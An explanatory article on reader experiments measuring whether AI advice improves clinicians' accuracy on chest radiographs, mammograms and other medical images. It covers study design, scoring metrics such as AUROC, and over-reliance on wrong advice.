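# Effects of AI Advice on Human Accuracy in Classifying Medical Images

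## What does an experiment on AI advice and image reading measure?

AI systems that classify medical images usually work alongside a person. A radiologist looks at a chest X-ray, sees an AI system's output beside it, and decides what to report. An accurate system does not necessarily make the radiologist more accurate, because people can dismiss good advice and follow bad advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device. Its guidance document *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which dates back to 2012, recommends how companies should compare clinicians' performance with and without the software. Researchers in medicine, computer science and economics have run many similar experiments.

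The *reader* is the person who classifies the image, and may be a radiologist, another clinician or someone with no medical training. *AI advice* is any AI output about the image that the reader sees. A reader's *unassisted accuracy* is accuracy without the advice, and *assisted accuracy* is accuracy with it. Most of this research aims to measure the difference between the two, which depends a good deal on what the reader has to decide, what the advice looks like, who reads which images, and how the researchers score the answers.

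### The task and the advice

Often the reader only has to say whether a finding is present, such as a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Other tasks have several possible answers. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 readers, most of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, chose among seven diagnoses for pigmented skin lesions. Researchers can also ask how probable a finding is. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists used a slider to give probabilities for a list of 104 chest conditions.

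Some experiments ask for both a likelihood and a yes-or-no answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) showed 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs. For each of 33 findings, the radiologists gave a likelihood in steps of ten percentage points and then called the finding present or absent. The likelihood gives more information. A reader who moves from 10% to 40% after seeing the advice has responded to it, but would probably answer "absent" both times.

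The advice can be just a label, such as "pneumothorax", or a probability. The veterinary radiologists saw both, with a confidence figure for every finding and a red flag wherever that figure reached 60%. The advice can also mark a region of the image. Readers in *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* (2023) saw labels together with boxes around the suspicious areas. The FDA warns that performance with such marks may depend on details such as their size, shape, number, and distance from the abnormality.

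Another approach is to retrieve similar images with known diagnoses and let the reader compare them. Language models can also give written advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Song and colleagues in which 10 readers worked through 100 chest imaging cases with a model's diagnostic suggestions and rationale.

The form of the advice has to suit the question. Tschandl and colleagues presented the output of one image classifier, a neural network from 2020 or earlier, in three ways. Readers' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, but it did not improve when they saw a single probability that the lesion was malignant or a set of similar images. The result for the single probability is not very surprising, since a probability of malignancy may help someone decide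 on a biopsy but does little to help them pick one diagnosis out of seven. A finding of "no benefit" therefore applies to one form of advice on one task, and the same system might have helped in another form.

Experiments also differ in when the reader sees the advice. In a *concurrent* protocol, the reader sees it together with the image. In a *sequential* protocol, the reader commits to a first answer, then sees the advice and may revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance in many fields besides medicine and found that 20 used sequential protocols and 4 used concurrent ones (some used both). Researchers prefer sequential protocols because recording the first answer lets them see which answers changed after the advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies with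 sequential protocols for the same reason.

In a sequential experiment, answering before seeing the AI's advice may change how people treat it. The veterinary radiologists who had to answer first agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its output immediately, whether the AI was right or wrong. Such an experiment is therefore an imperfect guide to a clinic where the advice is on the screen from the start.

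### Why an unassisted arm is needed

If readers with AI advice classify 83% of images correctly, we can judge the effect of the advice only by comparing that figure with how similar readers do on similar images without it. The AI system's own accuracy can't replace this comparison. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, the tool was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who relied on it more did only marginally better because they also accepted its errors. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve the performance of professional radiologists on average, a result that required an unassisted arm.

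Scores from earlier studies or hospital records are a poor substitute for testing readers without AI in the same experiment. Researchers often add extra diseased cases to a test set, and readers may see the image without the patient's history or other tests, both of which change how well people do. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), a review of how the FDA assesses such software, defends these choices because the aim is to isolate the effect of the AI aid, and the "absolute" performance of clinicians in the real world is a separate question. The experiment can isolate that effect only if readers work under the same conditions with and without AI, so the FDA recommends using the same reading method in both arms and drawing cases from the same population, if not using the very same cases.

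### Who reads what

The simplest comparison gives AI advice to one group of readers and not to another. Nobody sees an image twice, so memory of an earlier reading cannot affect the results. But readers differ in skill. Although random assignment evens this out on average, with only ten people per group, a couple of strong readers in one group can produce a difference that the AI did not cause.

An experiment can have every reader work both with and without AI advice, on different images, so that each reader serves as their own control. In one part of the experiment that Moehring and colleagues describe, each radiologist read 60 cases once each, 15 in each of four conditions: with or without AI advice, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The advice came from CheXpert, a Stanford model that gives probabilities for 14 chest conditions. Because no reader judged the same image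 both with and without advice, the data cannot show whether the advice changed a reader's mind about a particular case.

In a *crossover design* with repeated images, each reader classifies every image both with and without advice. The researchers split the images into two halves, A and B. In the first session a reader sees A without advice and B with it, and in the second session the conditions swap. General effects of the session, such as practice or fatigue, then affect both conditions equally and cancel out. The sessions are separated by a *washout*, a pause meant to let the reader's memory of the images fade. The FDA recommends at least four weeks and asks for supporting data from anyone who wants a shorter gap. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* (2023), on prostate MRI, used this design with 16 readers and a four-week interval.

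Some experiments are less careful about the time between readings. Another group of radiologists in the dataset of Moehring and colleagues read the same 60 cases four times, with pauses of at least two weeks, half the FDA's figure. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), three radiologists read 50 chest X-rays with and without AI help in a random, balanced order, but with no formal washout. Even when the order is balanced, a radiologist who still remembers the AI's advice will carry some of it into the unassisted reading, which would tend to make the benefit look smaller than it is.

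Testing every reader in the same order is probably a worse problem. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, all three readers worked unaided first and with AI a month later, so any gain from practice adds to the measured benefit of the AI.

People who read the same radiograph twice, a month apart, will sometimes give different answers, with or without advice. So even in a well-run crossover experiment, a changed answer on a single image is weak evidence that the advice changed it. The design is mainly useful for measuring average effects.

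Sequential reading within one session largely avoids this, because the two answers are only moments apart. But the FDA notes that it has its own confounders. Readers have had more time with the image by their second answer, which may explain some of the improvement. Readers who know that help is coming may also report less in their first answer than they would if it were final, which inflates the apparent benefit. The FDA suggests randomly selecting some cases to get no advice, and telling the reader this only after they have answered.

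All these designs need more than one reader and more than one image. If one radiologist improves on 500 images, the result may be peculiar to that radiologist, and if 50 radiologists improve on three images, it may be peculiar to those images. Researchers therefore use *multi-reader multi-case* studies, in which several readers read the same set of cases. When every reader reads every case in every condition, the study is *fully crossed*. This gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, because when nearly every reader gets an image wrong, researchers can attribute the errors to the image's difficulty rather than to the individual readers. The prostate study was a crossover but was not fully crossed, because it divided 480 cases among 16 readers, with 30 cases per reader and one reader per case.

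The analysis has to allow for both sources of variation. Ten readers with 100 images give 1,000 answers, but far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (2014), a systematic review, found a median of six readers per study, and fewer than ten in 69% of studies. With six readers, one unusual person can move the average noticeably. Moehring and colleagues' study, with 227 radiologists and 324 cases, is unusually large for this field.

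### Scoring the answers

To score readers, researchers need a *reference standard*, the answer they treat as true. It may come from a biopsy, a later scan or an expert panel's judgment. Moehring and colleagues used a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive diagnosis. If the panel is wrong about an image, a reader who was right is marked wrong, so how researchers build the standard can change a study's result.

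For a yes-or-no task each answer is a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a true negative (TN) or a false negative (FN). Three measures follow:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases.

Take an invented example with 100 radiographs, of which 20 show a pneumothorax. One reader goes through them alone and later with AI advice.

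| | Alone | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 14 | 17 |
| False negatives | 6 | 3 |
| False positives | 8 | 14 |
| True negatives | 72 | 66 |
| Sensitivity | 14/20 = 70% | 17/20 = 85% |
| Specificity | 72/80 = 90% | 66/80 = 82.5% |
| Accuracy | 86/100 = 86% | 83/100 = 83% |

With the advice, the reader finds three more cases of pneumothorax and raises six more false alarms. Accuracy falls because it counts missed cases and false alarms equally. A doctor who thinks a missed pneumothorax is much worse than an unnecessary second look may still prefer the assisted reader.

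Accuracy also depends on *prevalence*, the share of cases in the set that have the condition:

Accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

If half of the radiographs showed a pneumothorax instead of a fifth, and this reader's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, accuracy would be 80% alone and 83.75% with AI, so the advice would appear to help. With these rates, the advice raises accuracy only when prevalence is above one third. Accuracy can be nearly meaningless when a condition is rare. In Fogliato and colleagues' dog X-rays, only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so a reader who answered "absent" every time would have been about 93% accurate.

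Sensitivity and specificity avoid this arithmetic, but they raise a different difficulty. A reader who simply becomes readier to say "pneumothorax" will gain sensitivity and lose specificity without getting any better at telling diseased from healthy lungs. The usual way to separate the two is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity as the threshold for a positive call moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals a probability that is easier to think about:

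AUROC = P(diseased case scores higher than healthy case) + ½ × P(the two score the same)

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a reader rates disease as more likely in a randomly chosen diseased case than in a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one diseased and one healthy case. If the reader gives only yes-or-no answers, most of the ranking information is missing, and the AUC reduces to the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.80 for the reader alone and about 0.84 with AI. By this measure the reader improved, even though accuracy fell on the same 100 answers. This doesn't prove that the reader became better at telling diseased cases from healthy ones, because both results could lie on the same ROC curve, with the reader using a more lenient threshold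 the second time.

The FDA suggests using a rating scale of, for example, 7 or 100 points to calculate the AUROC. It wants sensitivity and specificity to come from an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A reader who halved every probability would keep exactly the same AUROC while badly understating the risk. Where readers give probabilities, researchers can use the *absolute probability error* instead:

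Absolute error = | reader's probability − reference probability |

Researchers can measure a reader's error as the gap between the reader's estimated probability of disease and a reference probability, averaged over cases. The reference probability can be the mean of an expert panel's estimates, or 100% for diseased cases and 0% for healthy ones. If the panel's mean is 80% and a reader moves from 30% to 45% after seeing the advice, the error falls from 50 percentage points to 35, although the reader still thinks disease is less likely than not.

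When the reference is either 0% or 100%, readers can lower their expected error by overstating their confidence. If a reader correctly estimates a 70% chance of disease, reporting 70% gives an expected error of 42 points, while reporting 100% gives only 30. This is one reason to prefer a panel's mean as the reference where one is available.

### Following advice and refusing it

These totals don't show how many answers changed. In the pneumothorax example, true positives could have risen from 14 to 17 because the reader found three more cases and lost none. The reader could also have found all six missed cases but followed the AI's advice and changed three correct answers to wrong ones. Only case-by-case records can show whether the advice introduced new errors in this way.

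*Over-reliance* is following wrong AI advice, most clearly when the reader's first answer was right. *Under-reliance* is keeping a wrong answer when the AI advice is right. *Automation bias* is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves relative to one's own evidence.

Researchers can count over-reliance and under-reliance in the answers, and they do so in several ways. Automation bias is harder to establish because it concerns how the reader weighed the evidence. A single case of over-reliance does not prove bias, since a sensible reader will follow a usually correct AI system when an image is ambiguous and will sometimes be wrong as a result.

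Over-reliance can also occur when AI advice improves overall accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (2020), 12 dermatologists sorted images into melanomas and harmless moles, first alone and then with a neural network's advice. Their sensitivity rose from 59.4% to 74.6%, their specificity barely changed, and their accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%. But when a dermatologist had been right and the network was wrong, the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time.

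## Does AI advice make clinicians more accurate on chest radiographs?

Experiments on chest radiographs have produced conflicting results. In many reader studies, clinicians find more disease with AI advice, and in some they also get better at telling diseased patients from healthy ones. But the largest experiment found no average improvement among 227 radiologists, and a 2026 study of four commercial tools found none either. Differences in the tools, the readers, the findings and the scoring probably explain much of the disagreement.

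### The largest experiment

Agarwal and colleagues released a paper on their experiment in 2023 and revised it in November 2025 and August 2026, with the same main findings. Moehring and colleagues describe the same experiment, in which radiologists worked with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history.

The patient's history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a white patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. The AI system, CheXpert, used only the image, so this half of the experiment tested whether radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks.

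CheXpert is a 2019 research model trained on 224,316 radiographs from 65,240 patients, but Agarwal and colleagues consider it similar to the commercial products that followed. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, saw its output for 50 example patients and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a final survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Confusion about the tool is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

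The experiment had three parts:

- 159 radiologists read 60 cases once each.
- 33 radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group, read 60 cases in all four conditions. Their answers moved towards the AI's output only in sessions where they could see it, which suggests that the washout worked.
- 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then the same 50 with it.

The main analysis covers two broad categories, airspace opacity (a white area where the lung should look dark) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem with the heart or the structures around it). CheXpert's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have matched the expert panel better by copying its answers. The researchers also estimated that the best possible combination of the radiologists' answers and the AI's would reach 0.88. So there was room for improvement, but the radiologists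 did not achieve it:

| Information added | Distance from the AI's probability | Error against the expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| AI probabilities | 18.3% smaller | No significant change |
| Clinical history | No significant change | 4.0% smaller |

The radiologists responded to the AI, but on average it did not make them more accurate. The history reduced their average error of about 22 percentage points by 4.0%, which is only about one point. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of that size, so it would probably have detected a similar benefit from the AI. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

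The AI was more accurate than the radiologists on average, but it was less accurate on some cases, and they moved towards its predictions on some of those too. The advice improved their answers when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and made them worse when its prediction was uncertain. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the radiologists did not become more accurate overall.

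The result held regardless of how the researchers turned the panel's probabilities into a reference standard, and it held when they kept only the cases where the panel's average probability clearly favored one answer. Offering some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed these patients, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result.

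The main limitation is that the AI system is old. A better system would give confident, correct advice more often, and the same radiologists might well benefit from it.

The researchers published the radiologists' answers as a dataset, Collab-CXR. Radiologists are expensive to recruit (the researchers paid teleradiology companies a piece rate of $7.50 to $13), so the dataset is useful for testing theories about human–AI collaboration without running a new experiment.

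### Four commercial tools

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* summarises a study by Lemke and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich, which tested four commercial AI tools. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read 1,861 radiographs from 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once without AI and once with each tool, with 14 days between sessions. They looked for infiltrates (hazy areas that often indicate infection), pleural effusions (fluid around the lung), mediastinal masses, pneumothorax and nodules.

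None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For effusions and nodules, several radiologists were less accurate with a particular tool than without it, because they raised more false alarms. But three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, saving a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and some asked for a senior colleague's opinion less often when they used certain tools.

Four of the five also felt more confident. If their accuracy did not improve, their calibration got worse, unless they had been underconfident before.

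The lack of an overall gain is more convincing than the evidence of harm. Five radiologists, four tools and five findings give 100 comparisons, some of which will look bad by chance. The reference standard may also have produced some of the false alarms. It came from the final clinical reports, supplemented by CT where available. If a tool marked a real nodule that the report had missed, and the patient had no CT, a radiologist who accepted the advice would have been scored as wrong.

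### Studies that found a benefit

Earlier studies were more encouraging. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model*, had 20 radiologists read 2,568 cases with and without AI advice, three months apart, and scored their accuracy on 127 findings. With the advice, the radiologists were more accurate on 102 findings and not meaningfully less accurate on another 19, according to the trade publication Hospital Healthcare. The model alone was more accurate than the unassisted radiologists on 117 of the 124 findings it could predict.

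This result may not contradict Agarwal and colleagues, though it seems to, since the AI outperformed most of the people it advised in both experiments. A count of improved findings does not measure how large the improvements were, and a study with 20 readers and more than 2,000 cases can detect quite small ones.

In *Association of Artificial Intelligence–Aided Chest Radiograph Interpretation With Reader Performance and Efficiency* (2022), Ahn, Ebrahimian and colleagues gave readers an AI system's output alongside radiographs from 497 patients. The system checked for pneumothorax, nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and pleural effusion. Readers performed better with it and finished their reports 3.9 seconds sooner, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study*.

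AuntMinnie's *AI improves x-ray reads for rads with varying experience* covers a study of another commercial system, ChestView. The AI increased sensitivity for thoracic radiologists, general radiologists and residents without affecting specificity, so the gain did not come merely from a greater willingness to report disease. Some of the researchers were consultants to Gleamer, which makes ChestView.

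A more recent experiment found the largest improvements among inexperienced readers. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, asked 18 readers at a hospital in Taiwan to look for pneumothorax on 125 radiographs, of which 52 showed one. They included radiographers, who take the X-rays, as well as doctors. The adviser was Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial system that marks suspicious areas on the image and gives a percentage likelihood for each abnormality. Its AUROC without any human involvement was 0.965. The readers' AUROCs were as follows:

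| Readers (three per group) | Alone | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | +0.025 |
| Senior radiology residents | 0.850 | 0.889 | +0.039 |
| Senior radiographers | 0.840 | 0.879 | +0.039 |
| Junior radiology residents | 0.777 | 0.864 | +0.087 |
| Postgraduate-year residents | 0.711 | 0.832 | +0.121 |
| Junior radiographers | 0.607 | 0.837 | +0.230 |

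All the readers worked alone first and with AI a month later, so practice may account for some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to account for most of it. Agarwal and colleagues found no effect of practice on the quality of their radiologists' diagnoses, and a reader who is barely better than chance would not normally become competent within a month.

Although the gains were large, no group did as well with AI as the AI did alone. The gap for board-certified radiologists is small enough to be due to chance, but the junior radiographers would have done much better by copying the system's likelihoods.

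Another study with Lunit's software shows how much the verdict can depend on the scoring. Giuliani, Masci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, tested two radiologists in Rome with less than a year of experience. They read 500 radiographs alone, and went through them again with AI three months later. Over all findings together, the results were:

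| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist, alone | 80.6% | 93.2% |
| First radiologist, with AI | 99.7% | 87.8% |
| Second radiologist, alone | 82.9% | 95.5% |
| Second radiologist, with AI | 99.0% | 89.5% |
| AI alone | 96.9% | 63.9% |

With the AI, both radiologists missed almost nothing but raised more false alarms. We can calculate from these rates that the advice makes the first radiologist more accurate only when more than about 22% of cases are positive, and the second only when more than about 27% are. The same advice would have made both less accurate at screening healthy people.

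The sensitivity figures are also questionable because the senior radiologist who set the reference standard used the same software. If the AI flagged something doubtful and both the senior and the junior radiologist accepted it, the study counted it as a correct finding. This would tend to raise the measured benefit of the AI, though it is hard to say by how much.

A third recent study, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), measured doctors' intention to order a CT scan rather than their accuracy. It showed 20 radiographs, half of them with a pneumothorax, to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. The doctors first said whether they saw a pneumothorax. They then saw the output of hChestXR, a commercial system, and said whether they would order a CT scan. The share of cases in which they intended to order one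 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The increase was 31.6 percentage points for patients with a pneumothorax and 5.7 points for the others.

Doctors initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times in the subtle cases, and they ordered a CT in 211 of these after seeing the AI's output. The researchers report that the share of subtle cases "captured" rose from 54.8% to 85.0%. But this share could not fall, because they counted a case as captured if the doctor either recognised it at first or ordered a scan afterwards.

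The researchers also included only radiographs on which the AI was correct. Their experiment is decent evidence that emergency doctors act on correct alerts, but it didn't test whether they would be more accurate with a tool that makes mistakes. The rise in scans may also be partly an artefact. Doctors ordered more scans for healthy patients although the AI had marked nothing on their radiographs, perhaps because the questions were worded differently before and after the advice.

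### Advice from vision-language models

The systems above score a fixed list of findings. A *vision-language model* takes in an image and writes text about it, so it can draft a whole report for the radiologist to correct. Few experiments have tested such models as advisers.

AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes how five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without draft reports from AIRead, a model made by the company Soombit.ai. Reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) rose from 84.3% to 90.8%, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026). The review also notes that the study's corresponding author worked for the developer. The time saving is large, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker because sensitivity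 improved only for certain findings, and a rise in sensitivity may come with more false alarms.

In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a specialised vision-language model suggested parts of the report as the radiologist wrote it. The three radiologists wrote 7.8% faster on average, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The time saving on complex reports was clearer, at 18%. Report quality stayed about the same, so there is no sign that accuracy rose or fell.

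Other researchers have tested the models without testing their effect on a reader. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three thoracic radiologists compare reports by five vision-language models, including AIRead, with reports by radiologists. Such comparisons can show which models write good reports, but a good report may not improve its reader's judgment.

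In September 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported that the FDA had cleared one of the first chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. None of the experiments above tested advice from a general-purpose model of late 2026. Such models may read radiographs much better than CheXpert, but it is not yet known whether radiologists would make better use of their advice.

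### Why the results differ

Some tools are much better than others. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of seven companies' products on chest X-rays from 5,235 patients. Their sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. A radiologist can't gain much from a tool that misses about four in five cancers, and may become less accurate by treating the absence of a flag as reassurance.

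Two tools can also err in opposite directions. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) compared two commercial products on 1,707 radiographs, checking their results against CT scans. One was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and pleural effusions, and the other was more specific for the same findings. A reader who follows the more sensitive tool will probably find more disease but raise more false alarms, while one who follows the other would be more cautious about reporting these findings.

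But the quality of the tool can't be the whole explanation, because CheXpert was more accurate than most of the radiologists it failed to help. The readers' starting accuracy also matters. Board-certified radiologists had much less to gain than the junior radiographers in Taiwan, who had an AUROC of 0.607 alone and would have been helped by nearly any use of a system that scores 0.965.

Other studies fit this pattern. The European Society of Radiology (ESR) describes an experiment in which Lunit's software helped radiology residents find more lung cancers on screening radiographs. The residents also recommended chest CT more often, in 70.2% of cases with the software and 54.7% without it. Health Imaging's *AI spots missed findings on chest X-rays, aiding nonradiologists in emergency setting* reports that non-radiologists in a German emergency unit made more accurate diagnoses with AI. But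 the radiologists in the four-tool study were fairly junior and did not improve, so inexperience alone does not guarantee a benefit. The gap in accuracy between the tool and the reader on the particular finding is probably a better guide to whether AI will help.

AI advice also suits some findings better than others. A pneumothorax often appears as a thin line at the edge of the lung, and a reader can check the place a tool has marked. CheXpert's advice was a probability with no marked region, and a 45% probability of "airspace opacity" gives a radiologist little to check. This may partly explain why the pneumothorax study found gains and Agarwal and colleagues did not, though no experiment has varied this factor alone.

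The effect of AI advice can vary by finding, even with the same tool and reader. With Lunit's software, the first radiologist in Rome went from 61.5% to 100% sensitivity for nodules, while specificity fell from 95.8% to 85.4%. For pneumothorax, the same radiologist's sensitivity stayed at 93.8% and specificity fell from 100% to 99.1%. Testing only nodules would therefore have shown much larger changes in accuracy than testing only pneumothorax.

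Company involvement is another possible explanation, since people with ties to the developers worked on several of the positive studies. It may influence which tools and cases researchers choose, or which results they publish. But Ho and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest and still found large gains.

The choice of metric explains only some of the disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues measured errors in probability, while Ho and colleagues and Seah and colleagues used the AUROC, which can be high even when the stated probabilities are inaccurate. But recalibrating each radiologist's probabilities in the larger experiment did not change the pattern of results.

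The choice of metric matters more for the commercial tools, which tend to raise both sensitivity and the number of false alarms. These false alarms reduce accuracy more in consecutive patients, like those in Munich, than on a test set like Taiwan's, where 42% of the radiographs showed a pneumothorax.

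## What happens when clinicians are given wrong advice?

An average effect near zero, like the one Agarwal and colleagues found, can hide gains from right advice and losses from wrong advice. To study the losses, researchers pick cases that an AI system gets wrong, or write wrong advice themselves and present it as an AI system's. Clinicians follow much of this advice. In the two best-known experiments, accuracy was 37 to 60 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice. Nobody in those experiments worked without advice, so we can't tell how much of the gap is loss from wrong advice and how much is gain from right advice. Newer experiments that also measured accuracy without advice found that wrong advice lowered it by about 5 to 32 percentage points.

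### Wrong diagnoses on chest radiographs

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor read eight chest X-rays online, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was wrong in two cases, chosen at random for each doctor, and right in the other six.

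Human experts wrote all the advice, including plausible findings to support the wrong diagnoses, and no AI system was involved. Some doctors read that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as performing on a par with experts.

Radiologists were right an estimated 50% of the time when the advice was wrong and 90% when it was right. For the other doctors, the estimates are about 38% and 75%. The wrong-advice estimates are calculated from how many doctors got both of their wrong-advice cases right and how many got both wrong. The right-advice estimates add the gains given in the paper, which states that radiologists did "40.10% better" with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors 37.53% better. These gains must be percentage points, because 90% for radiologists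 fits the paper's regression results, while a relative gain of 40% would give only about 71%.

Doctors who rejected wrong advice counted as correct even if the diagnosis they gave instead was also wrong, so the true accuracy with wrong advice may be lower than these figures.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI system, while the other doctors made no clear distinction. But labeling the advice as AI had no significant effect on accuracy in either group, so the radiologists' opinion of AI advice poorly predicted how they used it. Radiologists also rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, but still accepted the wrong advice about half the time.

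Gaube and colleagues concluded that doctors tend to agree with advice whatever its source. A more recent study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), suggests that the source can matter. In that study, a second reader made the final decision after seeing a first opinion from either an AI system or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But the AI and the human first readers made different mistakes, and the AI's may have been easier to spot. Gaube and colleagues changed only the stated source of the advice, so their study is a better test of whether the source matters.

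### Are some doctors especially easy to mislead?

In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, 27.5% of the radiologists and 41.7% of the other doctors were "susceptible", meaning they were wrong every time the advice was wrong. Another 28.3% of the radiologists and 17.3% of the other doctors rejected all the wrong advice they saw.

This sounds like a gullible minority and a sceptical one, but "every time" means twice. A doctor who accepts wrong advice half the time, at random, will be wrong on both cases 25% of the time. We can do the calculation with the actual error rates:

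| | Error rate per wrong-advice case | Wrong both times, expected by chance | Wrong both times, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 49.6% | 24.6% (34 people) | 27.5% (38 people) |
| Other doctors | 62.2% | 38.7% (49 people) | 41.7% (53 people) |

The expected figures are calculated as if all doctors in a group were equally easy to mislead. The observed figures are only four people higher in each group, which could well be due to chance. None of the measured characteristics, such as years of practice and attitude to AI, significantly predicted who was susceptible, which is also what we'd expect if the differences between doctors were mostly due to chance. Some doctors probably are easier to mislead than others, but two cases per doctor are far too few to identify them.

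### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to each read 50 mammograms and give every one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

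| Radiologists | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Radiologists in the three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time in those cases. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

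Individual differences again look small once experience is taken into account. Within each experience group, the standard deviation of readers' accuracy with wrong suggestions was 9 to 14 points. With only 12 cases per reader, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 to 14 points.

These percentages may not hold in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, nothing depended on the answers, and the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in clinical use. The 12 mammograms may also have been harder than the rest, which would explain some of the gap. A wrong BI-RADS category may be only one step away from the right one, so it does not always mean a missed cancer or a false alarm.

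### What the missing unassisted arm hides

Neither experiment measured how well the same doctors would have done without advice. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Gaube and colleagues deliberately left out an unassisted group. They thought human advice was the more useful comparison because doctors can already ask a colleague for an opinion, and they noted that judging a suggested diagnosis is a different task from coming up with one.

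Without an unassisted arm, though, we can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice. The gap is the sum of the two:

Gap = (accuracy with right advice − unassisted accuracy) + (unassisted accuracy − accuracy with wrong advice)

For Gaube and colleagues' radiologists, the gap is roughly 90% − 50% = 40 points. Here is how it would divide under three assumed values of unassisted accuracy:

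| Unassisted accuracy (assumed) | Benefit of right advice | Harm of wrong advice | Advice helps overall if it is right in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5 points | 35 points | 87.5% of cases |
| 70% | 20 points | 20 points | 50% of cases |
| 55% | 35 points | 5 points | 12.5% of cases |

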